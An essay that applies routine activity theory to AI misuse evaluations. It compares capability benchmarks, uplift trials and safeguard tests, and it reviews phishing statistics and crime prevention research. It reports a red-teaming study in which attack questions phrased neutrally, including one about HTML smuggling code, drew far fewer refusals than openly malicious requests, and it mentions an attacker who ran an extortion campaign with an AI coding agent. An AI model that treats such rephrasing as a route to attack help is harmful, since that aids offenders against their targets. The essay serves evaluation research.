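# AI misuse evaluations built on offender, target and guardian

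## The three conditions for a crime, and how AI misuse is tested

In 1979, the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory, under which a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Criminologists had mostly asked why certain people turn to crime. Cohen and Felson assumed that such people exist and studied the situations in which offences happen, which are often easier to change than the people.

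The theory is decades older than today's AI systems, but it is relevant to testing them for misuse. Companies and government institutes test whether an AI model could help somebody commit fraud, break into computers or cause other serious harm. Most of these tests measure only the model, but an actual offence also depends on who is using the model, what they target and whether anybody notices in time.

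### Rising crime in a richer country

Cohen and Felson began *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) with a puzzle about the United States. Crime rose steeply in the 1960s, even though incomes rose, unemployment dropped and more young people in the cities finished school. Those changes should have reduced crime if poverty, unemployment and poor schooling cause it. Between 1960 and 1975, the reported burglary rate roughly tripled and the robbery rate more than tripled.

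Their answer was that daily life had changed. More married women took paid jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty during the day and people spent more of their time among strangers. Shops also sold more goods that were worth stealing and easy to carry. Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a guide for the British Home Office, write that crime can increase even with the same number of offenders if there are more targets, or if offenders can get to targets while nobody is guarding them.

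To test the idea, Cohen and Felson built a measure called the household activity ratio. For each year from 1947 to 1974 they took the number of married women who lived with their husbands and were in the labour force, added the number of households without a married couple, and divided the sum by the total number of households. In a town of 100 households, with 30 working wives and 25 households of single or otherwise unmarried people, the ratio would be 0.55. It stands for the share of households at higher risk, either because their members spend more time away from home or because they are likely to own extra sets of things that thieves want. (Two single people own two televisions where a couple might own one.)

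The ratio rose over the period, and Cohen and Felson found that a higher ratio was associated with higher official rates of homicide, rape, aggravated assault, robbery and burglary, after they controlled for unemployment and the share of young people in the population. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one country and fewer than thirty yearly figures, and much else in American life changed in those years.

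Cohen and Felson found in the Sears mail-order catalogue that the lightest television weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Felson and Clarke later called the weight of the smallest television on sale each year the best predictor of annual burglary rates. They credit transistors and plastics with putting large numbers of light, durable and valuable objects into ordinary homes. A correlation between two long trends is weak evidence of cause, but the mechanism is plausible because one person can carry a 15-pound television out of a house.

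The British criminologist Mike Sutton points out in *Routine Activity Theory's 'Mindless' Chemistry Meme masquerades as a theory of crime* (2018) that in 1978 Hindelang and colleagues had already published an account closely related to Cohen and Felson's. The earlier account tied people's risk of becoming victims to their lifestyles.

### Offender, target and guardian

The offender is whoever commits the harmful act. Cohen and Felson wrote of both "likely" and "motivated" offenders in 1979, and Felson later settled on "likely". That word suits the theory better, because "motivated" raises the question of where the motive came from, which routine activity theory doesn't answer. As Felson and Clarke explain, the approach took the likely offender as given and concentrated on the target and the guardian.

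Some later writers included capability in their description of the offender. Sutton quotes a 2001 text on burglary by Curtin and colleagues, who replaced Felson's phrase with "capable and motivated offender" and did not say why. The change makes little difference for burglary, which most adults are capable of, but it matters a good deal for AI misuse because AI often changes the offender's ability. An evaluator who starts by assuming a capable offender can't measure that effect.

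An AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions with little human direction, might also do something harmful that nobody asked for. Calling the agent an offender in that case is an analogy, because the theory's offenders are people and the crime data behind the theory doesn't cover software that acts by itself.

The target is the person, system, account or object at which the act is directed. Felson and Clarke prefer the word to "victim" because the victim may be nowhere near. When a burglar takes a television, the television is the target, and its owner is usually out. They give four criteria for how suitable a target is, which criminologists remember by the acronym VIVA:

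- Value: how much the offender wants the target. Thieves will take the latest pop CD from a record shop and leave a Beethoven CD of about the same price.
- Inertia: for goods, simply the weight. Small electronics disappear more often than heavy items, unless the heavy item has wheels or a motor.
- Visibility: how exposed the target is to offenders, as when someone flashes banknotes in public or leaves valuables by a window.
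- Access: how easily the offender can get to the target, given the layout of the streets or the distance from the door.

All four describe the target as the offender sees it. A firm may value its customer list most, while a thief wants only the petty cash. Suitability also changes over time. Felson and Clarke describe four stages in the life of a product (innovation, growth, mass marketing and saturation) and say most theft happens in the middle two, when many people want the product and not everyone can afford it. Their example in 1998 was the laptop computer.

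Weight doesn't matter online, so the nearest equivalent to inertia is how hard a target is to move or exploit. A bank account with a low daily transfer limit has high inertia in this sense, as does a server with every security update installed.

A guardian is a person or mechanism that protects a target and can detect or interrupt an offence. Felson and Clarke had in mind mostly neighbours, co-workers and doormen rather than police officers. These people prevent crime by being present, often without knowing it. Felson, in *Those Who Discourage Crime* (1995), gives the example of a retired person at home, whose presence may also protect the house next door. Two people walking down a street guard each other against a mugger.

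A guardian must be capable as well as present. A neighbour who mistakes a burglar for a plumber won't prevent the burglary. *The capable guardian in routine activities theory* (Hollis, Felson and Welsh, 2013) reviews more than thirty years of research, over which the term had grown looser as others interpreted and expanded it, and proposes a refined definition in keeping with the original. For testing, it helps to break capability into three parts: whether the guardian is watching, whether it can recognise an offence, and whether it will act on what it finds.

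Those parts matter more when the guardian is automated. A person at a window can deter a burglar just by being visible. Most offenders can't see a bank's fraud filter, so it deters few of them and has to catch the fraudulent payment.

### Handlers and place managers

In 1986, Felson added the role of handler, someone who can restrain the offender, as a guardian protects the target. The name comes from the idea that family ties attach a "handle" to a young person, which a parent or anyone else who recognises the youth can grasp. This control works only if the ties exist and somebody nearby knows whose child this is, as people in a village usually do. In Felson's account, cars and big cities weakened this control even over young people with good families, because they could now misbehave where nobody knew them.

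The third protective role, the place manager, came from the criminologist John Eck, who studied illegal drug markets in the early 1990s and noticed how much depended on whoever ran the building. Place managers include landlords, receptionists, bus drivers and bar owners. In online crime, they include the payment services, web hosts and social platforms that control the setting of an offence. *Super Controllers* (Sampson and Eck, 2008), a presentation for police, observes that managers aim to keep the place functioning well and are concerned with crime only so far as it interferes with that. For example, a motel owner can tolerate drug dealing in a room for a long time if the room is paid for.

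In Sampson and Eck's version, a crime needs an offender, a target and a place, and any one effective handler, guardian or manager is enough to prevent it "or at least, lower the chances". They add that insurers, courts, regulators and the press can make a reluctant protector do the job. In one of their examples, an insurer threatens to raise a car rental firm's premiums unless the firm reduces thefts of its cars.

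The company that runs an AI model is best described as a handler, though this stretches the term. Sampson and Eck define a handler as someone with an emotional bond to the offender, which an AI company doesn't have with its users. But Felson had already widened the role in 1995 to include people who restrain others as part of their job, such as a school principal who talks truants back into class. An AI company can similarly see what a user asks for, refuse the request and close the account. It loses this control when the user opens another account under a false name, much as parents lose control of a teenager who is in a distant part of the city. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer has no such control over those users.

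Felson ranked these protectors by how strongly they feel responsible. Owners, relatives and friends come highest, then employees with the specific duty, then other employees, and bystanders last. A student, for example, watches her own bag more closely than a stranger does. Felson expected people lower on the scale to act less often and less directly. They might look for someone else to deal with the matter, and the offender may be gone by then. Jane Jacobs and Oscar Newman, who wrote on city life and building design, trusted passers-by to keep watch, but Pat Mayhew found that too large a crowd can leave each person waiting for another to act.

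### One burglary and one payment fraud

Two hypothetical offences illustrate the roles. In one, a burglar enters a flat on a weekday morning. In the other, a fraudster poses as a firm's regular supplier and e-mails the accounts clerk an invoice with new bank details, using an AI model to write the message.

| Role | Burglary of a flat | Payment fraud by e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | A man who knows the building is quiet after nine | The person posing as the supplier |
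| Target | A laptop on a table near the window | The firm's bank balance, reached through the clerk |
| Guardian | The tenant, if at home, or a neighbour across the landing | A colleague who telephones the supplier to confirm, or the bank's check on new payees |
| Handler | The burglar's older sister | The company that runs the AI model |
| Place manager | The caretaker at the front door | The e-mail provider and the payment service |

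In the burglary, the laptop scores high on all four criteria. It is valuable, light and visible from the street, and the window opens. The man would probably have walked on if the tenant had been working from home that day, or if the caretaker had asked him what he was doing there.

The fraud works in much the same way, with some differences that matter for testing. The balance is obviously valuable. The target is visible if the firm's website names the supplier and lists the clerk's address, and access is easy because anybody can e-mail the clerk. Prevention depends mostly on the guardians. If the firm confirms every change of bank details by telephone, on a number it already holds, even a very convincing invoice will usually fail.

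Researchers have applied the theory to online crime, and an encyclopedia article on *cyber routine activity theory* describes it as a situational explanation of cybercrime that keeps the same three elements. The original version is awkward to apply online because it requires the offender and the target to meet at one time and place, and the fraudster and the clerk never do. The message can wait in the clerk's inbox overnight while the fraudster approaches a thousand other clerks.

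### The objection from failed crimes

Sutton argues that the three-part model explains nothing, because nobody can know that a target was suitable or the guardians incapable until the crime has succeeded. On this view, the model only describes a completed crime and presents that description as a cause. If the three elements were in place beforehand, every attempt would succeed, but some burglars break into empty safes and some victims fight back. Sutton also objects that the model treats people like chemicals, when offenders act on what they perceive and are sometimes wrong about whether anyone is watching.

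Sutton collected 100 publications, including one by Sutton, that repeat the model as a causal explanation. Sutton stopped searching at 100, so the collection shows that the habit exists but not how common it is.

Felson and Clarke had offered a defence of sorts twenty years earlier. They argued that no crime can happen without the physical opportunity for it, and that a necessary condition is a cause in a strong sense. This does not fully answer the complaint, which is about how anyone recognises an opportunity in advance. Sutton is right about any study that infers a target's suitability from the outcome. Measuring the conditions first largely solves the problem, as Cohen and Felson did with their household ratio, which contains no crime figures. If an offence then fails, the failure is informative.

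Criminologists can rarely create opportunities for serious crime in an experiment. Felson and Clarke note that it would be unethical to do this with burglary and watch what happens, so they had to draw on experiments with small temptations. In one, researchers left stamped, addressed letters in the street and found that people were less likely to post the ones with money inside. AI evaluators have more freedom, because they can build an imitation firm with an imitation bank account, decide who guards it, and let a model try to steal from it as often as they like.

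### Four kinds of AI misuse test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The testers give the model a fixed set of tasks and usually report a success rate. The tasks may be exam questions on a dangerous subject, or exercises in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the theory's terms, this tests only the offender's means. No person with a purpose and a budget takes part. Some exercises include a target, but the testers have built it to allow a break-in, and often nobody is defending it.

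An uplift trial uses human participants to measure uplift, which is how much better an offender does with AI than the same offender would do with other available tools. One person can't attempt the same task twice as a beginner, so researchers randomly divide a group of people and give one half the AI model and the other half, say, a search engine. If 40% of the people with the model finish the task and 25% of the others do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. This is a much fuller test of the offender, although the participants are volunteers standing in for criminals. The target is commonly a harmless substitute, and the trial may have no guardian.

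Safeguard tests examine a provider's measures to prevent misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Testers pose as malicious users, try to get forbidden help from the model, and report how often they succeeded or how many hours it took. Most safeguards play the role of handler rather than guardian, because they restrain the user and aren't tied to any particular target. When the AI company turns the fraudster away, every clerk in the country is a little safer from that fraudster until the fraudster switches to another model. The tests don't cover the telephone call or the bank's check, which protect the clerk directly.

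The remaining method is to review real incidents. Analysts gather cases from account bans, police files, victims' reports and the news, and work out what the offender did and what part AI played. All three conditions are real in these cases, but nobody controlled them, so it is hard to say whether a fraud succeeded because the message was convincing or because the person who received it was in a hurry. The records also leave out frauds that nobody noticed and most failed attempts.

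So evaluators have fairly direct ways of testing the offender's means and the handler, but they give much less deliberate attention to the target and its guardians. How serious this gap is depends on whether they would learn more about real harm by specifying and varying the offender, target and guardian in each test than by reporting only what a model can do. No established set of AI misuse tests appears to rest on routine activity theory, so nobody can yet answer that from a track record. To test it with the invoice fraud, an evaluator could send the same AI-written invoices to two groups of imitation firms, one that telephones to confirm new bank details and one that does not. If the two groups lost nearly the same amount, specifying the guardian would have added little. If their losses differed widely, a score for the quality of the invoices would be a poor guide to how much money firms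 could lose.

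## What a capability score does and does not show

Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of how well it writes fake supplier invoices. For that ability to cause harm, a criminal still has to choose to use the model, and somebody has to lose money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make this point about computer crime in general in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, where they object to studies that treat a model's success on hacking exercises as direct evidence of risk.

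Risk assessors usually identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a score, identifies the hazard because its designers choose a dangerous skill to test. The score also gives some information about frequency, since criminals are more likely to use a tool that works. But frequency also depends on adoption, and the score gives no information about damage.

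### Adoption and damage

Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that lead attackers to adopt an AI tool:

- Cost: criminals who want money will switch to AI if it makes an existing operation much cheaper.
- Scale: AI may let a group work on many more victims at once than its human staff could handle.
- Ease of entry: people with little experience prefer tools that demand little skill or money.
- Evasion of defences: attackers favour a tool that gets past existing defences at least as well as their current method.

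Evaluators judge the likely damage by who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people do what used to take an expert. A capable group that wants to cause destruction can do more damage with the same tool than a petty fraudster can.

Most of these factors describe the offender. Evasion and novelty also concern guardians, since existing defences may miss a new kind of attack. The list largely leaves out the suitability of the target, which also matters. A gang that can write to ten thousand clerks will steal much less if most of the firms' accounts have low transfer limits.

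Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite attacks on image recognition as a precedent. A 2013 paper showed that small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. The paper has since been cited more than 18,000 times, and later researchers demonstrated attacks that might fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which a criminal had used such an attack to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

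### A test with 100 questions

The two researchers then applied their method to one kind of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for technical help during an operation. They wrote 100 questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques attackers have used, and paired each with a plain statement of its malicious purpose. In one pair, the statement is a request for help with code for "HTML smuggling", a way of hiding a malicious file inside a web page. The question includes the same code but is only about why it isn't saving to a file.

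The researchers tested both versions on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three leading models of 2024. The models answered 90% to 99% of the neutral questions and 64% to 81% of the openly malicious ones. They answered only 8% to 34% of a set of blunter requests from HarmBench, an earlier benchmark. Refusal rates therefore depend heavily on how openly a request states malicious intent. The company that runs the model often can't act as an effective handler here, because a system administrator might ask the same question for a good reason.

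Claude answered correctly 55% of the time, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda called the risk moderate, though the scores alone might have suggested that the models were dangerous. They judged that a chatbot saved an attacker some time, but neither let one person attack many more victims nor guided a complete beginner through a whole attack. They also saw no reason to think it made attacks harder to detect.

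That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of the time, but it rests mostly on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's judgement. They recommend measuring what attackers can do without AI but did not do so themselves. Their questions also left out the initial break-in and the move from one machine to the next. The figures are now old, and the two researchers expected accuracy to rise. They wrote that a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training might change their view of how much beginners gain.

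### Phishing after ChatGPT

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted source in order to get passwords, money or other information. Language models seemed likely to transform it because they write fluent e-mails cheaply, in any quantity and without a skilled operator. An e-mail without mistakes may also be more likely to pass a spam filter. On that reasoning, reports of phishing should have jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

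The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from companies and the public, recorded a gradual rise until the spring of 2023 and then a sudden fall. APWG attributed the fall to a company called Freenom ending its programme of free domain names.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing e-mails was probably not what held phishers back. Phishers also need an address for the fake login page, and a single place manager's decision seems to have changed the number of attacks more than a great improvement in writing tools did. The researchers allow that criminals may instead have been slow to take up AI, or that the tests may have measured the wrong skill. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers make their e-mails implausible on purpose, so that only the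 most gullible people reply.

The puzzle is weaker evidence than it appears because APWG's "attacks" are distinct phishing websites, however many messages lead to each one. If AI doubled the share of recipients who gave up their passwords, the count would not change. The invoice fraud needs no fake website, so the count would not include it.

The events of 2023 are also a poor guide to phishing now. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that attacks rose 10.1% over the previous quarter and that June had the highest monthly total since April 2023. The annual total changed less, from 3.76 million attacks in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025 (APWG, 2026). The third quarter of 2022, which Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks* covered as a record, still had more attacks than any quarter from the start of 2025 to mid-2026.

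| Quarter | Phishing attacks counted by APWG |
|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 274,681 |
| July–September 2022 (last full quarter before ChatGPT) | 1,270,883 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

The starting date greatly affects the size of the reported increase. In discussing AI's effect on phishing, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 311% increase from the second quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2025. But the count had already passed the 2025 level before ChatGPT came out.

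Other records differ on the size of the recent rise. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation in 2024. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives 191,561 for 2025, a slight fall, although total reported losses from online crime rose by 26% to $20.9 billion. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows 41% more attacks in May to July 2026 than in the three months before. The May to July total was only about 7% higher than the center's count a year earlier.

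The largest increases come from the security company Proofpoint. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint detected 1.5 times as much phishing worldwide as a year before, and 4.5 times as much in Europe. A company's detections depend on how many customers it has and how good its filters are, as well as on how much phishing there is.

Phishing seems to have increased in 2026, but none of these counts can show how much of the increase AI caused. The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to include a figure for crime assisted by AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts the losses at $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses, from more than 22,000 complaints. Victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote a message, and the bureau warned that the true number could be higher.

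A single group can also greatly affect the figures. APWG reports that attempts to trick firms into making wire transfers rose 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026. It attributes much of the rise to one group, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching with a forged e-mail conversation between the coaching firm and an executive.

### Thresholds that rest on benchmarks

Capability scores matter because AI companies base decisions on them. Several companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the thresholds for computer crime and found that many relied only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios.

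Part of their criticism is that companies worded their thresholds vaguely. Google's threshold was "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", which leaves open how much uplift is sufficient. Other companies referred to "meaningful" or "material" help. Companies also often didn't say whether they meant help for a beginner or an expert, although a model may be valuable to only one of them.

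The Berkeley researchers also object to yes-or-no cut-offs. With a cut-off of 60%, a company would treat a model that scores 59% as safe and one that scores 61% as dangerous, even though the difference could easily be chance. They propose using Bayesian networks to calculate probabilities instead.

Another fault is to compare each new model only with earlier AI. Suppose each new model lets a fraudster take 20% more money than the previous one did. No single release looks alarming, but after five releases the fraudster takes about two and a half times as much. A comparison with a fraudster who has no AI would reveal this growth.

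Companies could correct most of these faults and still test only capability. The AI company Magic, for example, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon described its user as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Better wording doesn't solve the harder problem that the same ability may be tolerable in one setting but not in another, depending on the defences and on who is attacking.

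### The case for testing capability alone

The case for testing the model by itself is still strong. Evaluators can give the same tasks to every new model, repeat them when somebody doubts the result, and finish before release. Crime records become available only after people have suffered losses. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't wait for such evidence when the possible harm is severe enough.

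Capability scores also make it easier to reach a decision. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience at the testing company Pattern Labs. They want thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely connected to a realistic threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them. They prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, mainly because experts can agree on them more easily. Experts can settle what counts as a dangerous skill while they design the test, but they might not agree on an estimate of next year's fraud losses by the time the company wants to release the model.

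Nobody knows which skills criminals will take up next. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors probably misses some crucial ones. They also set out the opposing view that broad testing gives early warning of abilities that look harmless today but could become useful to attackers after a change in technology.

Conditions outside the model can change while the model stays the same. An evaluator might find that AI-written invoices cause few losses because most firms telephone their suppliers. That finding will no longer hold if firms stop calling to save time. Shah and colleagues also point out that someone who steals a model, or downloads an open-weight one, can easily remove its safeguards with further training. They therefore recommend testing models whose safeguards don't hide their abilities, to set an upper limit on the risk.

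This is compatible with Jackson and colleagues' claim that evaluations establish only a lower limit on a model's abilities. A model that solves 30% of the tasks in testing might solve more for a better-equipped user. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised performance on a security benchmark up to twentyfold, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. An improvement of that size would turn a score of 4% into 80%. So a score puts an upper limit on the harm only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined criminal would.

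Gekker and colleagues also account for the setting. In their worked example, software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. One threshold they suggest is the ability to write malicious code that spreads through the network without standard security products detecting it. The example specifies an offender, a target and a guardian, but the result is still a capability score.

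### The inability argument

A low capability score can make further testing unnecessary. Some developers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a given use. Shah and colleagues describe safety cases based on inability, in which a model needs no special safeguards against misuse for a dangerous task if it can't do what the task requires.

A developer first describes how somebody could cause severe harm with the model and which abilities that person would need from it. The developer then sets a threshold at which the model would help significantly more than existing tools. Testers can't ask a volunteer to build a biological weapon, so they choose safer tasks that call for similar abilities, such as an exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. If the model does badly on these tasks despite a serious effort to get its best performance, the developer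 can conclude that it is below the threshold.

Where this argument holds, evaluators don't need to test targets or guardians. A model that can't write a usable invoice doesn't improve a fraudster's chances, whether or not the firm calls to confirm it. The fraud may still happen without the model's help.

The argument depends on the quality of the tests. If the safer tasks leave out something that the real one requires, or if the testers make too little effort, a dangerous model can appear harmless. Developers also can't test continuously, so a model in training may cross the threshold between tests. For this reason, Shah and colleagues describe leaving a safety margin, so that a warning comes some months before the model reaches the threshold.

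An argument that relies on a model being unable to do a task fails once the model can do it, even if the tests are perfect. Models have been able to write phishing e-mails for years. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. Criminals were already using AI in attacks before then. Jackson and colleagues describe an attacker with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to run a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations within a month.

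A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes a study in which people without expertise wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 people did actual laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed its several stages. An evaluator who scored only the written plans would have missed the difficulty of carrying them out.

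Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, Shah and colleagues propose that the developer argue from its safeguards, including refusals, monitoring and limits on who may use the model. The developer also employs a red team to play the attacker and try to get around the safeguards. Shah and colleagues write that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

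## Evidence that changing opportunities prevents crime

Varying the target and the guardian in an AI test is worthwhile only if those conditions affect crime. Criminologists have studied this for decades through situational crime prevention, changing the immediate setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* quotes a 1983 definition by Ronald Clarke, who developed the approach. He limited it to measures against "highly specific forms of crime", so a device that stops car thieves, for example, isn't expected to reduce shoplifting.

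The evidence is strong for a few ordinary crimes, such as car theft, and much thinner for crime online.

### Five aims and 25 techniques

In 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish published a chart of 25 techniques, five for each of five aims. The middle column below gives examples from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. The last column adapts each aim to the invoice fraud.

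| Aim | Example from the 25 techniques | Possible equivalent for the invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Steering locks and immobilisers in cars | Suppliers must log in to a portal to change their bank details |
| Raise the risk | Identity cards for taxi drivers | Banks check who is opening the account that receives the money |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | The bank holds payments to new accounts for two days, so that the firm can recall them |
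| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | The firm settles disputes with former employees before they turn into grudges |
| Remove excuses | Roadside boards that show drivers their speed | The AI company reminds users that posing as somebody else's supplier is fraud |

Reducing provocations and removing excuses are better suited to preventing crimes of temper and carelessness than planned fraud. A driver who sees their speed on a roadside display may slow down out of embarrassment, but a fraudster who has spent a week studying a firm's suppliers already knows the plan is illegal. An evaluator testing for fraud would probably learn more by varying effort, risk and reward.

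One technique for raising the effort a crime takes is to control tools, for example by restricting sales of spray paint to juveniles. An AI company that refuses to write a fake invoice does much the same. Refusals may also share the weakness of sales restrictions, since a teenager who can't buy paint in one shop can try another or ask an older friend.

### Immobilisers and car theft

An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by hot-wiring it. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule to estimate how many thefts the device prevented in the Netherlands.

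Simply comparing thefts of protected and unprotected cars would have been misleading, because protected cars are newer and thieves prefer cars of some ages to others. Comparing theft before and after the law would not have worked either, because governments may have acted in response to the large increase in car theft in the early 1990s, and theft might have fallen again without the law.

The law avoided both problems because it applied to cars by year of manufacture, regardless of their risk of theft. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, while other security features, such as central locking, spread more slowly. Van Ours and Vollaard could therefore use detailed 1995 to 2008 records on each model to compare theft rates for cars built before and after the change.

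The working paper version of *The engine immobiliser* estimated that the device halved the overall rate of car theft. The published version puts the reduction at 40%. Both estimates account for additional thefts of older cars by thieves who could no longer steal new ones. According to the published version, preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all. It takes that many cars because theft was already rare. In 1995, thieves stole about one Dutch car in 200.

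Thieves adapted to the engine immobilizer. During its first ten years, many switched to stealing older cars, though van Ours and Vollaard found no evidence that they took up motorcycle theft. Some stole car keys from jackets in restaurants, and others could haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key, but by then the immobilizer had prevented a great many thefts.

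The immobiliser evidence is about as good as evidence on crime prevention gets without a randomised trial. It still depends on the assumption that no other security feature arrived as suddenly as the immobiliser. The difference between the 50% and 40% estimates also suggests the result is sensitive to the choice of model.

Australia made immobilisers compulsory in new cars in 2001, and CrimeSolutions, a rating service of the US Justice Department, rates them "Effective" there because theft of cars with the device declined compared with theft of cars without it. This is weaker evidence than a fall in total car theft, because thieves could have switched to cars without immobilisers. If they went from stealing 50 new cars and 50 old ones each month to stealing 10 new and 90 old, theft of new cars would fall compared with theft of old ones, but the total would still be 100.

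Sensible-looking devices don't necessarily prevent crime. Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that burglar alarms reduce burglary on their own, although many people buy them.

### Cameras and street lighting

An immobiliser makes the target harder to steal, while security cameras and street lights are meant to improve guardianship. *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research on cameras and was commissioned by the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention. Its main result was an average reduction in crime of 13% across 76 studies, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018).

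The effect of CCTV varies widely around the average. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (2019), by the same researchers, found the largest and most consistent crime reductions in car parks. It also found that cameras worked better when staff actively monitored them than when monitoring was passive. This fits the idea that a guardian has to watch, recognise an offence and act on it. A camera that only records can't interrupt a theft, though it may help the police find the thief later.

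Most of these studies compare an area with cameras to a similar area without them. Councils often install cameras where crime has recently been bad, and crime would have fallen in some of those places anyway. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in the 2019 review.

In 2008, Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, who both worked on the camera review, published a review of 13 American and British studies of street lighting. Crime fell by about 21% in areas with better lighting compared with areas without it, and it fell about as much by day as by night. If the lights worked only by making offenders easier to see, they should have had little effect during the day. Welsh and Farrington thought it more likely that the improvements made residents prouder of their streets and readier to keep an eye on them. A measure can therefore reduce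 crime for a different reason from the one its designers had in mind, and copying it is risky in settings where the real reason doesn't apply.

### Whether crime simply moves elsewhere

The usual objection to such measures is that determined offenders will go somewhere else. Criminologists call this displacement, and the term also covers a change of time, target, method or type of offence. The opposite, called diffusion of benefits, can also happen. If burglars know that the police are watching some streets but don't know which ones, burglary may also fall in streets that nobody is watching.

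Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for both effects in 102 evaluations of situational prevention. They could check many of the evaluations for several kinds of movement, so they made more than 570 checks in all. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type.

| What could change | Number of checks | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion |
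|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore fairly common but far from inevitable, and diffusion was about as frequent. These percentages are shares of checks, not crimes, so they don't show how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount prevented in only 13 studies, all about movement between places. On average, less crime moved than was prevented.

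In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly judged that police operations in particular areas were more likely to lead to diffusion of benefits than to displacement.

The figures are best treated as rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a loose standard. More than half of the roughly 200 evaluations in the collection provided no way to check for either. The Center also warns that displacement can go unnoticed if offenders move to another jurisdiction or take up a crime that is hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

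AI evaluators can also learn little from the checks about changes of method, which only 49 of them covered. Nearly half tested whether crime moved from one place to another, which matters little for crimes committed by e-mail.

The Center explains that offenders often don't switch to another place, target or method when one opportunity is blocked, because they tend to keep to what they know. Learning another method takes time, and casual offenders often decide it isn't worth the trouble. When Sweden introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell greatly, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to a range of other crimes. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for an alternative.

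AI could make it easier for offenders to switch methods. A cheque fraudster once had to find somebody to teach them another kind of fraud, but a chatbot may now explain it in an afternoon. If so, displacement between methods could be more common among offenders who use AI than in the evaluations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed, which all predate such tools. An uplift trial could test this hypothesis by blocking participants' first method and recording how quickly they find a second.

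### Little good evidence online

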